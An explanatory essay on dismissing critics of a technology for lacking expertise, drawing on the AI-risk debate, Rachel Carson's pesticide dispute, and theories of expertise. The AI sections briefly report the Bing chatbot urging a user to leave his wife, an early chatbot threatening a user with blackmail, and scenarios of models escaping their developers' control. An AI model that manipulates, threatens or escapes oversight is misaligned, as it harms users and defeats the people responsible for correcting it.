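# Dismissing Critics of a Technology for Lacking Technical Knowledge

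## The reply that critics do not understand the technology

When someone warns that a technology is dangerous, its builders (the people and companies that design, make or sell it) often answer that the critic does not know how it works. This report calls that answer the lack-of-standing reply. Builders who give it deny that the critic has technical standing, meaning the knowledge, experience or credentials that would entitle a person to judge a technical question. Makers of pesticides and leaded petrol gave versions of this reply decades before the dispute over artificial intelligence (AI), where it is now common. The reply deserves careful consideration because builders usually know more about their technology than anyone else does, but they also usually have the most to lose if the public believes the warning.

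People who don't build the technology also give this reply. Edesess, a mathematician and economist who works on finance and energy, gave it in *Profound confusion vexes AI ‘doomers’* (2026), a column published in the newspaper China Daily on 5 January 2026. He was responding to people who think that advanced AI could lead to human extinction, and he discussed an example they often cite. In February 2023, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot about its "dark desires", and the chatbot went on to declare its love for him and advise him to leave his wife. Edesess argues that such a system learns which words tend to follow which, and that its training text included many romance novels, so it continued the conversation in that style. He writes that people who see the exchange as a warning sign "seem not to understand how LLMs work" (an LLM is a large language model,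 the kind of system behind the chatbot).

Edesess grants in the same sentence that these people "could surely explain it themselves when asked", and says earlier in the column that many of them are AI creators, so it is odd to call them ignorant.

### Language models and how companies train them

Ordinary software is a list of instructions. A programmer who writes a payroll program decides how it should compute tax, types in the rule, and can look for the faulty line when a payslip is wrong. With a language model, by contrast, engineers write the training code, and the training produces the model.

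*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of this process. The report is an assessment with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Engineers start with a neural network, a very large collection of simple calculating units arranged in layers and joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. They feed in a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to each word that might come next. An algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. In this first stage, called pre-training, these steps are repeated over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant,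 because a plausible continuation of a question may well be another question.

Developers therefore adjust the weights further, in a stage called post-training. They may train the model on examples of good answers, reward outputs that human raters prefer, or, in mathematics and programming, reward answers that a computer can verify. Finally, they build a product around the model, with a chat window, filters and perhaps access to the web. If they also give the model tools, a memory and a goal to pursue over many steps with little supervision, the result is an AI agent.

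"How it works" can therefore refer to three kinds of knowledge. Anyone can learn the outline of the training procedure from a textbook or a newspaper column. Builders know more than outsiders about what data a company used, what went wrong during development and how the model performed in internal tests, because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, these facts mostly stay inside the company. But often nobody can say why a particular model produced a particular sentence, because the relevant information is spread across billions of weights. A critic who cannot explain what the Bing chatbot wrote to Roose is no worse off than Microsoft, which, by Roose's account, could not explain it either.

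Edesess is right about pre-training, at least in outline, though his sketch leaves out everything that comes after it. But his conclusion that the chatbot "did precisely what it was designed to do" conflicts with Microsoft's own account. According to GeekWire, the company published a post on the chatbot's first week the evening before Roose's column appeared. *The new Bing & Edge* conceded that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could give replies that were not "in line with our designed tone". The output may have fitted the statistics of the training text very well, but it was not what the company wanted. Bengio and colleagues make the general point that a developer may train a model to predict the next word while wanting a helpful and accurate product, and that these two aims only partly coincide. They call an early version of one leading chatbot, which had threatened a user with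 blackmail, "misaligned" in the modest sense that nobody intended such outputs. They say it is unclear whether episodes like this foreshadow anything worse. The two sides disagree about that question, and a description of next-word prediction does not settle it.

### Catastrophic risk, and who warns of it

California's SB 53 (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the ways the legislators thought a model could cause such harm: giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human involvement, or escaping the control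 of its developer or user.

The public dispute is mostly about a far larger harm, loss of control. Bengio and colleagues use this term for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this could go as far as human extinction, while others find such outcomes implausible. A risk conclusion is a claim that a technology has a stated chance of causing a stated harm, and it matters greatly which one a critic is defending. Someone could accept a sizeable chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack and still think extinction extremely unlikely.

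The builders in this dispute include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the leading models, and Nvidia, which sells the chips. An outside critic is someone who warns about a technology without having worked on building it. The best known in this dispute are Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, and his colleague Nate Soares, who together published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Pope Leo, another outside critic, said in September 2026 that people should take fears about AI doom seriously because many AI specialists had raised them (The Indian Express, *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not ‘fake news’*). Pointing out that he cannot train a neural network would not answer him, because he never claimed to be relying on his own knowledge of the subject.

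Other critics work inside the AI laboratories and are familiar with the technology. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with hundreds of other researchers and executives, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* reprints the statement, with some sarcasm about executives who warn the public about their own product.

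### Three things the reply can mean

Sometimes the reply means "you lack credentials". In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, said that AI developers believed their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. One detractor described him as an entry-level employee. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called that description absurd, since Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI alone. Marcus disagrees with Coxon about the risk of extinction, but he separated what Coxon could report, which was what people at the two companies were thinking, from claims that were speculative or outside his expertise. A critic's credentials can support some of his claims without supporting all of them.

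At other times the reply means that critics have made a particular mistake. Edesess makes this charge when he says that his opponents read "insidious agency" into a machine that is merely continuing text. Whether this is a mistake can be checked without knowing who made it. Experts in computer science could make it too, and avoiding it doesn't require technical training. If Edesess is right, the Bing episode doesn't support the fear of extinction, but any other arguments for that fear still have to be answered individually.

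The third meaning is "people like you need not be heard". This dismisses a whole class of speakers, often for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. In Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*, the investor Steve Eisman calls the warnings "all nonsense" and says that nervous AI companies are trying to manufacture a crisis to bring on regulation. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports a similar suspicion from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. The suspicion may be correct, but it identifies no error in the warnings, and it can equally be directed at the people who voice it. Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’* observes that Huang's own company sits at the centre of the AI boom. In BOL News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang pushes back on AI doomsday claims*, Huang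 answers that Nvidia would lose value if its products were not safe. This exchange is about Nvidia's financial interests and does not address whether the warnings are correct.

Speakers shift from one meaning to another without noticing. The only evidence in the China Daily column concerns one alleged mistake about one chatbot, but the headline attributes "profound confusion" to a whole camp, and readers are likely to remember the headline.

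### The reply as an argument

It helps to write the reasoning out.

1. The critic lacks technical knowledge of the system.
2. Judging the risk requires that knowledge.
3. So the critic's judgement is no reason to believe in the risk.
4. So the risk may be set aside.

The first line is a claim about a person that one can often check, and sometimes it is plainly true. In the China Daily case it is hard to see how it could be true, because Edesess thinks his opponents could explain the technology well. He objects to the inference they draw from it. People can know the facts and still draw a bad inference from them.

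The strength of the second line of argument depends on which knowledge and which risk are at issue. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: AI systems would need the capabilities to undermine human control and a propensity to use them harmfully, and people would have to deploy the systems where they could do damage, for instance with access to power grids or financial systems. Engineers can reasonably claim to know the most about capabilities. Propensity is harder to judge, since developers cannot fully predict how a model will behave. Deployment depends largely on commercial pressure and on what governments permit, and training neural networks for years gives engineers no special insight into either.

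If both premises do hold, line 3 follows, provided the critic has offered only an opinion. The case is different if the critic offers an argument that listeners can check. The literature on ad hominem arguments is relevant to that case, as is the literature on the "courtier's reply", the retort that a critic has not studied the subject deeply enough to object. Line 4 still does not follow from line 3, because the risk is the same even if the critic's warning is worthless.

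If a nervous passenger who knows nothing about aircraft announces that the left engine is going to fail, his prediction is not evidence either way about the engine. The other passengers have good reason to stay calm because of the record of inspections and millions of safe flights, not because he is ignorant. If he said the same thing about a home-made aircraft that nobody had inspected, he would be just as ignorant, but they would have much less reason to stay on board.

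Probability theory makes the point exact. Write R for "the risk is real" and W for "the critic gives the warning". By Bayes' rule, the probability of R after hearing the warning is

P(R | W) = P(W | R) × P(R) / [P(W | R) × P(R) + P(W | not R) × P(not R)].

If the warning is worthless, the critic would have been just as likely to give it whether or not the risk was real, so P(W | R) equals P(W | not R). The two terms then cancel, and P(R | W) equals P(R). A listener who put the risk at, say, 2% before the warning should still put it at 2% afterwards. For the warning to lower that estimate, the critic would have to be more likely to give it when there is no danger than when there is, which is true of few people.

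So line 4 needs a separate premise that the risk was negligible to begin with. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, argued for such a premise early in 2024 in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He also criticised his opponents, writing that many of them had never taken seriously how hard it is to act on imperfect information, which he attributed to their movement's origins in an online community. But his main argument is about the risk and does not depend on who they are. He granted that even specialists "don't really understand how it works", and compared the situation to the use of steam power before there was much of a science of thermodynamics. He argued that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" and that predictions of doom had neither observations nor a robust theory behind them. He added that an AI system bent on conquest would need physical tools, that people would notice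 it acquiring them, and that they could destroy the data centres on which it ran. Some of his reasons, such as his claim that language models could not draw up detailed plans and carry them out, depended on the models of the day, so anyone using them now has to check them against current systems.

Disputing a critic's evidence goes in the same direction, but less far. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answer critics who tell them that their work at the AI company Mechanize will destroy the world. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book is not filled with the evidence its title suggests. This is a better answer than pointing to the pair's credentials, but taken alone it still gets no further than line 3, since a book without evidence leaves the risk as it was before publication.

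Two other claims are often used to supply the missing premise. The first is a builder's assurance that the danger is not real. Huang told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, which is a claim about the risk and not just about the people who fear it. But Financial Express reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who are also builders, want to slow the development of the most advanced models. A listener who relies on a builder's word needs some reason to trust Huang over them. The second claim is that people have looked for the danger and have not found it. The strength of this evidence depends on how thorough the search was. Bengio and colleagues caution that an AI system is not necessarily low-risk just because testers attacked it to expose its weaknesses and found no serious risk. Faults frequently escape such tests, especially when the testers have limited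 access or resources. Aircraft inspectors are better placed to find faults because they have long experience of how engines fail.

Even Ball, who had the right kind of premise and called the risk minuscule, still wanted the federal government to know where the largest AI data centres were, who worked in them and broadly what they were doing, so that it could act quickly in a disaster.

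## When a critic's lack of expertise counts against a warning

Suppose a shopkeeper who lives below a dam says that it is going to fail. If he offers only his conviction, he is giving testimony, a claim that rests on his word, and listeners are right to ask what he knows about dams. If he instead shows them the operator's published readings, in which water is seeping through the wall at twice the rate the operator's own safety manual allows, he is giving an argument. His ignorance of engineering does not affect the numbers, which anyone who can read the two documents can compare.

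The lack-of-standing reply therefore has some force against testimony and much less against an argument that listeners can check. Most warnings contain both, so a listener has to judge each claim separately. The shopkeeper may be right about the readings and still be guessing when he says the wall will give way by spring.

### How much a warner's competence is worth

An invented example shows what is at stake when a builder attacks a critic's testimony. Suppose 20 of 1,000 dams are dangerous, so that before anyone speaks, a given dam has a 2% chance of being dangerous. A competent warner raises the alarm at 80% of the dangerous dams (16 of them) and at 20% of the safe ones (196 of 980). Of these 212 alarms, 16 are correct, so someone who hears one should put the chance of danger at about 7.5%.

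A second warner knows nothing about dams and raises the alarm at half of the dangerous ones and half of the safe ones. Of his 500 alarms, 10 are correct, which is 2% again. A third, who knows a little, raises the alarm at 60% of the dangerous dams and 50% of the safe ones. If he warns about a dam, the chance that it is dangerous rises to about 2.4%.

If a builder shows that a critic resembles the second warner rather than the first, listeners should lower their estimate of the risk from 7.5% to 2%. But step 4 of the reply still requires the separate premise that the starting risk is negligible, and few people who live below a dam would call 2% negligible. Whether 2% is tolerable depends on how bad the harm would be and how much it would cost to prevent, and the critic's training has no bearing on either.

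Competence matters here only because it widens the gap between how often a critic warns when there is danger and how often he warns when there is none. An engineer who condemned every dam he inspected would give no information about which dams were unsafe, whatever his degrees. A layman who passes on what good engineers have told him can be nearly as informative as they are. Pope Leo's remarks about AI, which rested on the fears of specialists, are second-hand testimony of this kind.

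### The courtier's reply

A builder can answer a critic's argument by saying that the critic has not studied the subject. In 2006, the biologist PZ Myers named this answer "the courtier's reply." Reviewers had complained that Richard Dawkins showed little knowledge of theology in *The God Delusion*, his book against religion. On his blog, Myers parodied them as a courtier in Andersen's tale of the naked emperor. The courtier protests that the emperor's critic has not read the learned treatises on imperial boots and hats. People have since used the term for any answer that points to what a critic has not read instead of rebutting the argument.

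The courtier is ridiculous because nothing in his treatises bears on whether the emperor is dressed. In other cases the knowledge the critic lacks is relevant, and we can tell by checking whether the respondent ever shows how it defeats the argument. Suppose a visitor feels a skyscraper sway in the wind and concludes that it is about to collapse. An engineer could show him where he went wrong by explaining that designers intend tall buildings to bend, and by giving him the design limit and the measured movement. If she said only "you have no training in structures", she would be giving the courtier's reply.

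A serious objection to this test is that people without training cannot check some arguments at all. Few readers can judge whether a feeding experiment on rats used enough animals, or whether its results apply to humans. The rest have to take some premises of an argument about toxicology on trust, and the critic's competence is again relevant to those premises.

The objection is correct, but it helps builders less than they might hope. A listener who cannot follow the critic's argument usually cannot follow the technical rebuttal either, and has to choose whose word to take. If the critic cites a published experiment, the listener relies on the experimenters for the result, and has to trust the critic only to report it accurately and not to leave out experiments with contrary results.

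### Attacks on the speaker

Hitchcock argues in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* that attacking the speaker is not a fallacy, though logic textbooks usually treat it as one. On the definition he adopts, a fallacy is a mistake in reasoning that people make fairly often and that tends to deceive. He argues that real personal attacks don't fit this definition, because some are relevant and the rest aren't reasoning at all. If he is right, a critic accused of ignorance can't dismiss the accusation just by calling it an ad hominem fallacy.

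Hitchcock's example of a relevant attack comes from the dispute over Canadian seal hunting. In 2006 the actress Brigitte Bardot appealed for an end to the hunt. An executive of the Fur Council of Canada wrote to a newspaper that French courts had repeatedly convicted her of inciting hatred, and asked whether she was fit to teach Canadians about compassion. Hitchcock concludes that it was legitimate to attack her standing, because press reports had attributed no arguments to her and had covered her appeal mainly because she was famous. Another reader then pointed out that the fur industry profits from the hunt. Hitchcock considers this equally legitimate, because it gives people a reason to examine the executive's letter carefully.

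Other attacks change the subject. Hitchcock recalls an exchange in the Canadian parliament in 1970 about whether a government plane could reach Biafra, in West Africa. A member who had bought the plane for the government said it could, with stops on the way. The prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, joked that it wouldn't need to stop if the member breathed into the tank, implying he was a drunk. Hitchcock calls this a diversion. He thinks it may deserve blame but isn't a mistake in reasoning, because Trudeau wasn't reasoning.

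This account is more useful than the textbook one, and it fits the distinction between testimony and argument. Bardot's critics could attack her standing because she had offered little else. But Hitchcock's conclusion helps builders less than his title suggests. He accepts that it would be a mistake to treat a person's bias as proof that their position is wrong, and doubts only that people really do this. Even if he is right about speakers, diverting attention from a warning can still leave an audience believing that someone has answered it.

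### Epistemic trespassing

The best case for discounting a critic who lacks expertise comes from the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, and it doesn't rely on insults or suspicion about motives. His *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) discusses people who are competent in one field and pass judgement in another where they are not. Linus Pauling won Nobel prizes for chemistry and for peace, then announced that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers ran studies and did not find the effects he claimed. Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science, while vitamin manufacturers paid for his campaign. Ballantyne also lists Dawkins as a suspected trespasser, though Myers defended Dawkins against the charge that he knew too little theology.

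Ballantyne takes expertise in a field to consist of having enough of the relevant evidence to answer the field's questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Many questions draw on several fields, and he calls these "hybridized". Finding out what killed the dinosaurs, for instance, requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. A geologist who gives a confident answer using geology alone knows there is relevant evidence she hasn't taken into account. Ballantyne argues that this gives her a reason to be less confident, unless she has a good excuse.

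Ballantyne considers three excuses and thinks each rarely applies. The trespasser may say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, but it is hard to know that about a field one hasn't studied. She may say that her own evidence settles the matter, but then she needs to explain why informed people are still arguing. Or she may say that her skills carry over. They sometimes do. In an experiment published in 1941, researchers had schoolboys in Cincinnati shoot at an underwater target, and when the depth changed, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted in fewer shots than boys who hadn't. But Ballantyne reports that attempts to carry skills from one field to another often run into obstacles, and that people who fail often believe they have succeeded. Even when her skills do carry over, the trespasser still lacks the other field's evidence.

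A critic's lack of expertise can be a problem for their arguments as well as their testimony. A reader can check every fact the critic cites, find each one correct, and still be misled because the argument omits evidence the critic didn't know about. Someone who knows the field would notice the omission.

Still, Ballantyne's case supports less than the lack-of-standing reply usually claims. He objects to confident opinions on questions outside one's competence, but not to investigating those questions, and he allows a non-expert to say what follows if another field's findings are correct. He also notes that a person may be able to catch an expert in a contradiction without trespassing, as Socrates often did. He leaves ordinary people with no special expertise in any technical field for another occasion. Most importantly, he says that discovering one has trespassed is evidence about how one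 reached a belief, and doesn't bear directly on whether the belief is true. In the dam example, that discovery returns the listener to 2%.

People who build a technology can also lack relevant expertise. Whether a technology will cause a catastrophe is nearly always a question that spans several fields. An AI engineer who is certain that governments would step in before anything went badly wrong is making a political science judgment outside their own field.

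Other writers think Ballantyne draws the line too tightly, or doubt that anyone can draw it fairly. The economics blogger Noah Smith asks in his Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. If builders can define the field as "people who build this", they can exclude nearly every critic in advance. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers can appeal to relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But trespassers must also, they say, have a good sense of whom to defer to and how, which means taking specialists' opinions, and the state of their debates, very seriously.

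### Rachel Carson and *Silent Spring*

In September 1962 Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring*, a book about the damage done by DDT and other synthetic insecticides. She complained that people who knew little about the dangers were using these chemicals indiscriminately and exposing the public to them without its consent, but she did not ask for a ban on all of them.

Carson was a trained biologist whose record Anelli, Krupke and Prasad (2006) set out in *Professional Entomology and the 44 Noisy Years since Silent Spring Part 1*. She took a master's degree in zoology at Johns Hopkins University in 1932, with research on catfish embryos, and gave up her doctorate two years later to support her family during the Depression. She then worked for the federal government for 16 years, first as an aquatic biologist and eventually as editor-in-chief of the Fish and Wildlife Service. Her duties included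 statistical analysis and comparing research findings from different sources, and as early as 1944 she worked on a series of reports on the effects of DDT. That record includes no comparable work in medicine or human toxicology. By Ballantyne's definition, she was trespassing when she wrote about cancer, though her writing on fish and birds was close to her own field.

Her opponents made no such distinction. Krupke, Prasad and Anelli (2007) describe the campaign against her in *Professional Entomology and the 44 Noisy Years since Silent Spring Part 2*. Robert White-Stevens of the chemical company American Cyanamid, who became the industry's chief spokesman, called her "a fanatic defender of the cult of the balance of nature". A nutrition foundation funded by 54 chemical and food companies sent out a "Fact Kit" and complained in the covering letter that "health quacks" were promoting the book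 as if a scientist had written it. Fredrick Stare, a nutritionist at Harvard, also saw no evidence in the book that justified calling her a scientist. White-Stevens also said that if people followed Carson's teachings they would return to the Dark Ages. That was a prediction about life without pesticides, which she had not proposed, and it needed evidence of its own.

*Silence, Miss Carson* (Darby, 1962), a review of Carson's book in *Chemical & Engineering News*, gave the fullest statement of the reply. William Darby was head of biochemistry at Vanderbilt University and a past chairman of the National Academy of Sciences' committee on food protection. He listed the eminent bodies that had found agricultural chemicals safe when properly used, compared Carson's qualifications with those of "our distinguished scientific leaders and statesmen", and concluded that "this book should be ignored".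 He added that, logically, he ought to be able to end the review there.

Hitchcock might defend Darby by saying that advising people to ignore a book is not the same as calling it false. Darby also said the book could be ignored because it contained no facts that serious scientists in the area didn't already know. But this reason undermines the appeal to Carson's qualifications, because if specialists already knew the facts, those facts did not depend on her competence.

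Some specialists had been saying much the same for years. In 1947, a committee of economic entomologists (scientists who study insect pests) warned that large-scale use of the new insecticides was approaching "hazardous proportions". Anelli and colleagues quote the committee's document and remark that Carson could have written it herself.

Darby said he could have stopped there, but he went on to raise objections that readers could check, and these pass the test for the courtier's reply. He said that Carson had not produced one example of a person harmed by pesticide residues on food. He accused her of treating anything toxic in some quantity as a poison in any quantity, which would make salt and water poisons. To counter what he took to be her view of spraying to control disease, he cited a campaign in Mexico that since 1957 had cut the number of people living in malarial areas from 18 million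 to 1.5 million. He also explained that regulators usually set the permitted residue at a hundredth of the smallest dose that has any effect on the most sensitive of at least two animal species.

President Kennedy had meanwhile asked his science advisers to investigate Carson's claims, according to Environment & Society Portal's *The US Federal Government Responds*. Their report, the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Use of Pesticides* (1963), partly supported each side. The committee held that the country must keep using pesticides, judged DDT's toxicity to humans to be low, and found that residues on food in interstate trade rarely exceeded the legal limits. Darby had been right, or nearly right, on those points.

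The committee's evidence on wildlife was grim. Bird deaths had approached 80% in some heavily treated areas. DDT spraying had twice killed nearly all of a year's young salmon in a Canadian river. At Clear Lake in California, an insecticide had become more concentrated at each step from water to plankton to fish, and the grebes that ate the fish had died. Carson had described the salmon and grebe deaths in her book.

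The committee also found that officials had based decisions about safety on weaker evidence than decisions about whether a pesticide worked. It confirmed the hundredfold rule that Darby had described, but found that regulators had set limits for four compounds, including dieldrin and chlordane, although nobody had established a dose that left animals unharmed. Darby, who had all the relevant credentials, had described the rule without mentioning these exceptions. The committee recommended that "elimination of the use of persistent toxic pesticides should be the goal", and suggested that federal agencies first restrict wide-scale use of these pesticides except where disease control required it.

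Darby had named the members of this committee among the responsible scientists whose judgement he said Carson ignored. He had also named Emil Mrak, who in 1969 chaired a federal commission that recommended ending nearly all use of DDT in the United States within two years. A reader who followed Darby's advice to trust the authorities would have ended up fairly close to Carson's position.

Anelli and colleagues classified the book's roughly 500 references and found that 80% were to scientific literature, about half of those to journals and review articles. Another 8% were letters to Carson, which readers could not look up, so they had to take her word for what the letters said. Krupke and colleagues report that an early reviewer, Davis, checked 23 of her more striking examples and figures. He found the facts "essentially correct", but thought that she had selected them heavily and sometimes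 stretched their interpretation. He also noted that she had left out the great successes of chemical pest control. Selective use of evidence is the weakness that Ballantyne's argument would lead one to look for, and readers could not have found it by checking her citations one at a time.

Other claims rested on little more than Carson's judgement. She told her readers that the town in her opening chapter, emptied of life by pesticides, was imaginary. In 1959 she had admitted to her editor that nobody yet knew what a lifetime's exposure would do to people. The committee agreed, and thought this uncertainty was a reason for more research and tighter controls. As late as 2007 Krupke and colleagues could find no unequivocal epidemiological evidence that DDT causes cancer, although the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as probably carcinogenic in 2015. Carson's case was stronger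 on the harm to fish and birds of prey, which was closer to her training and much better established by then.

The response to Robert Rudd suggests that Carson's training was not what chiefly bothered her opponents. In 1964 Rudd published a book for scientists that reached the same conclusions as hers. Two years later, one of Carson's defenders observed that her critics had largely ignored Rudd, and that they could not fault his professional status or his style. This evidence is only suggestive, because a book for specialists threatened the industry less than a bestseller did, and critics may have seen no need to answer it.

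Carson used the lack-of-standing reply herself. She wrote that the entomologist was not "qualified by training" to look for the side effects of his own spraying, and that leading advocates of chemical control depended on the industry for their research money and sometimes for their jobs. She could point to published papers that acknowledged the funding, but she never published evidence that it had altered anyone's results. Krupke and colleagues, who reviewed the history more than 40 years later, knew of no study that had found any.

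## Kinds of expertise and who can judge a risk

Carson and her critics each accused the other side of having the wrong training. Neither side could say which training the question required, so readers of *Silent Spring* had no rule for choosing between them. Forty years later, Harry Collins and Robert Evans, two sociologists at Cardiff University, tried to supply such a rule.

Collins and Evans (2002) note in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* that governments usually have to make technical decisions before scientists agree. Examples include whether people may eat British beef after an outbreak of cattle disease and whether to build another nuclear power station. If governments leave such decisions to a small group of certified experts, the public may refuse to accept them. Collins and Evans call this the problem of legitimacy. Their colleagues had worked on it for thirty years, largely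 by showing that people without certificates often know things that matter. That work raised the problem of extension, which is how to decide who should take part in a technical decision, and where to draw the limit, if certificates don't settle it.

Collins and Evans think experience should determine who can judge a risk. They would include people who have done the relevant work, with or without a degree, and exclude scientists from other specialisms along with everyone else. They also think the habit of granting scientists authority purely for their scientific training "has often been misleading and damaging".

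Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of competence. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a technical field and add to it. Interactional expertise is fluency in the field's language and reasoning without the ability to do its practical work. They drew the distinction from their own field, where a sociologist who studies physicists has to learn to discuss physics but rarely does any. They also describe "referred" expertise, which the manager of a large scientific project needs. She can't do every team's work, but she knows what it involves because she has done comparable work elsewhere.

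The scheme doesn't always favour outsiders. In July 1984 the Central Electricity Generating Board, which ran nuclear power stations in Britain, crashed a train at high speed into a flask of the kind it used to carry spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman said on television that anyone not convinced by this would never be convinced by anything. Other experts noticed that the organisers had removed the wheels from the wagon carrying the flask. Wheels could have dug into the ground and made the impact worse. There were also no rails beyond the point of impact, and a rail might have pierced the flask. Viewers couldn't have known that either detail mattered. The board gained by inviting laypeople to judge, and Collins and Evans conclude that a narrower group, including experts chosen by environmental campaigners, would have judged better.

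### The sociologist who passed as a physicist

Physics World's *Spot the physicist* raises the question of what it means to have interactional expertise, that is, to learn the language of a practice in which you can't fully take part. Collins answered it by testing himself. In 1972 he began interviewing physicists who were looking for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts, and from the mid-1990s he went to nearly all their conferences. In *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) says he could talk physics with them over dinner but couldn't do a calculation, help with the apparatus or contribute to a paper.

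The test resembles Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, in which a judge tries to tell a person from a machine by their written answers. One gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and a second answered them, as did Collins. Nine others in the field then read both sets of answers without names, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven couldn't say which was his, and the other two thought Collins was the real physicist. According to *Faking it for physicists* (2006), Collins told reporters at the time that outsiders can develop "a kind of expertise" in a scientific field.

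That striking result comes from a very small test, which compared one unusually dedicated sociologist with one physicist, who may have performed worse than usual. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) go further and conjecture that someone who has only talked with practitioners could in principle match them in any test that uses language alone. They acknowledge that this may be wrong, and they describe the early tests as "noisy" and inefficient.

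In 2015 Collins ran a larger version with eight new questions. One asked why the designers of a future detector wanted to put it underground and cool it to very low temperatures. Collins answered alongside three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his research. Four other gravitational-wave physicists marked each answer from 1 ("does not know" the subject) to 4 ("knows" it), for a maximum of 32. The three gravitational-wave physicists averaged 27 and Collins scored 25. The astronomers and astrophysicists averaged 19, and the social scientists 17.

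Physics graduates with offices near the specialists scored about two points higher than career social scientists. This supports Collins and Evans's view that scientists have little special authority outside their own specialism, though three people are a small sample.

Another result supports the builders' side. Two social scientists with no connection to the subject also marked the answers, and they found every group about equally expert, giving each between 17 and 20. A listener in that position can't tell who knows the subject by hearing both sides talk, so it makes sense to ask what the speakers have worked on.

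The test has an important limit for judging warnings, because markers reward the answers that their field accepts. Collins gave the physicists low marks on the underground detector because he remembered that its designers mainly wanted to escape disturbances from the wind, which changes the density of the air and so its gravitational pull. Physicists had thought so in 2005, when his answer would have earned full marks. By 2015 they had decided that tiny seismic ripples in the ground were the serious problem, and Collins had missed the change. If they had been wrong about the ripples, he would still have needed to agree with them to earn full marks. Similarly, a critic of AI who can talk like an engineer has shown that he knows what engineers believe, but the engineers may still be wrong about the danger.

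### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

The standard example of contributory expertise without credentials comes from the fells, the high open pastures of Cumbria in north-west England. In late April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and within days thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium onto British hills. Nisbet (2026) reports in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* that lamb from the Cumbrian fells contained 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, above the official limit of 1,000. (One becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) On 20 June the Ministry of Agriculture banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks.

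Three weeks was a reasonable figure if one accepted the ministry's assumptions. Lambs excrete caesium quickly, and the amount in their bodies halves about every 12 days. A lamb that starts at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram and takes in no more will therefore contain, after *t* days,

1,500 × (1/2)^(t/12),

which comes to about 450 after three weeks, less than half the limit.

But the lambs did take in more caesium. Scientists had studied caesium in lowland clay, which binds it so tightly that plants can't absorb it, and they assumed that the soil on the fells would do the same. Caesium stays mobile in the acid, peaty soil there, so the grass took it up and the lambs ate it again. On 24 July the government extended the ban indefinitely. The restrictions at first covered about 9,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep across the United Kingdom. The last ones ended on 1 June 2012, 26 years after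 the restrictions began.

In *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, the sociologist Brian Wynne drew on long interviews with the Cumbrian farmers. He doesn't claim that the farmers spotted the mistake about soil chemistry. Some ecologists told him afterwards that they had known about it and had warned the government, but that an advisory system dominated by a physicist's way of thinking had ignored them. If the ecologists were right, the ministry made its first error because it took advice from the wrong scientists.

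The farmers knew how to keep sheep on a fell. Officials advised them to keep lambs on the cleaner valley grass until the caesium dropped. These farms have so little valley grass that the extra animals would have reduced it "to a desert in days", as one farmer put it, and damaged the next year's breeding. One official expected the sheep to recover on bought-in fodder and mentioned straw, which the farmers had never known a sheep to eat.

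In the clearest case, scientists spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, at different concentrations on plots of fell and fenced sheep into each plot to see whether it helped. The farmers told them that fell sheep are used to roaming open land and would lose condition in a pen, which would ruin the results. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly gave up the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

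Collins and Evans say that these farmers had contributory expertise, in some respects greater than the ministry's. They reject the usual label "lay expertise" because the farmers were a small group of specialists who had no certificates. They also distinguish the farmers' knowledge from their ownership of the farms. Suppose London financiers had bought the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers' money would have been at stake, but anyone planning an experiment with penned sheep would still have needed to ask the farmers.

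The farmers lacked interactional expertise, since they couldn't put their knowledge in a form that officials recognised. Collins and Evans point out that only one side needs this ability, so the ministry's scientists could have learned to talk to farmers instead. In San Francisco, researchers let AIDS activists into the discussion of how to test treatments only after the activists had learned the language of clinical research.

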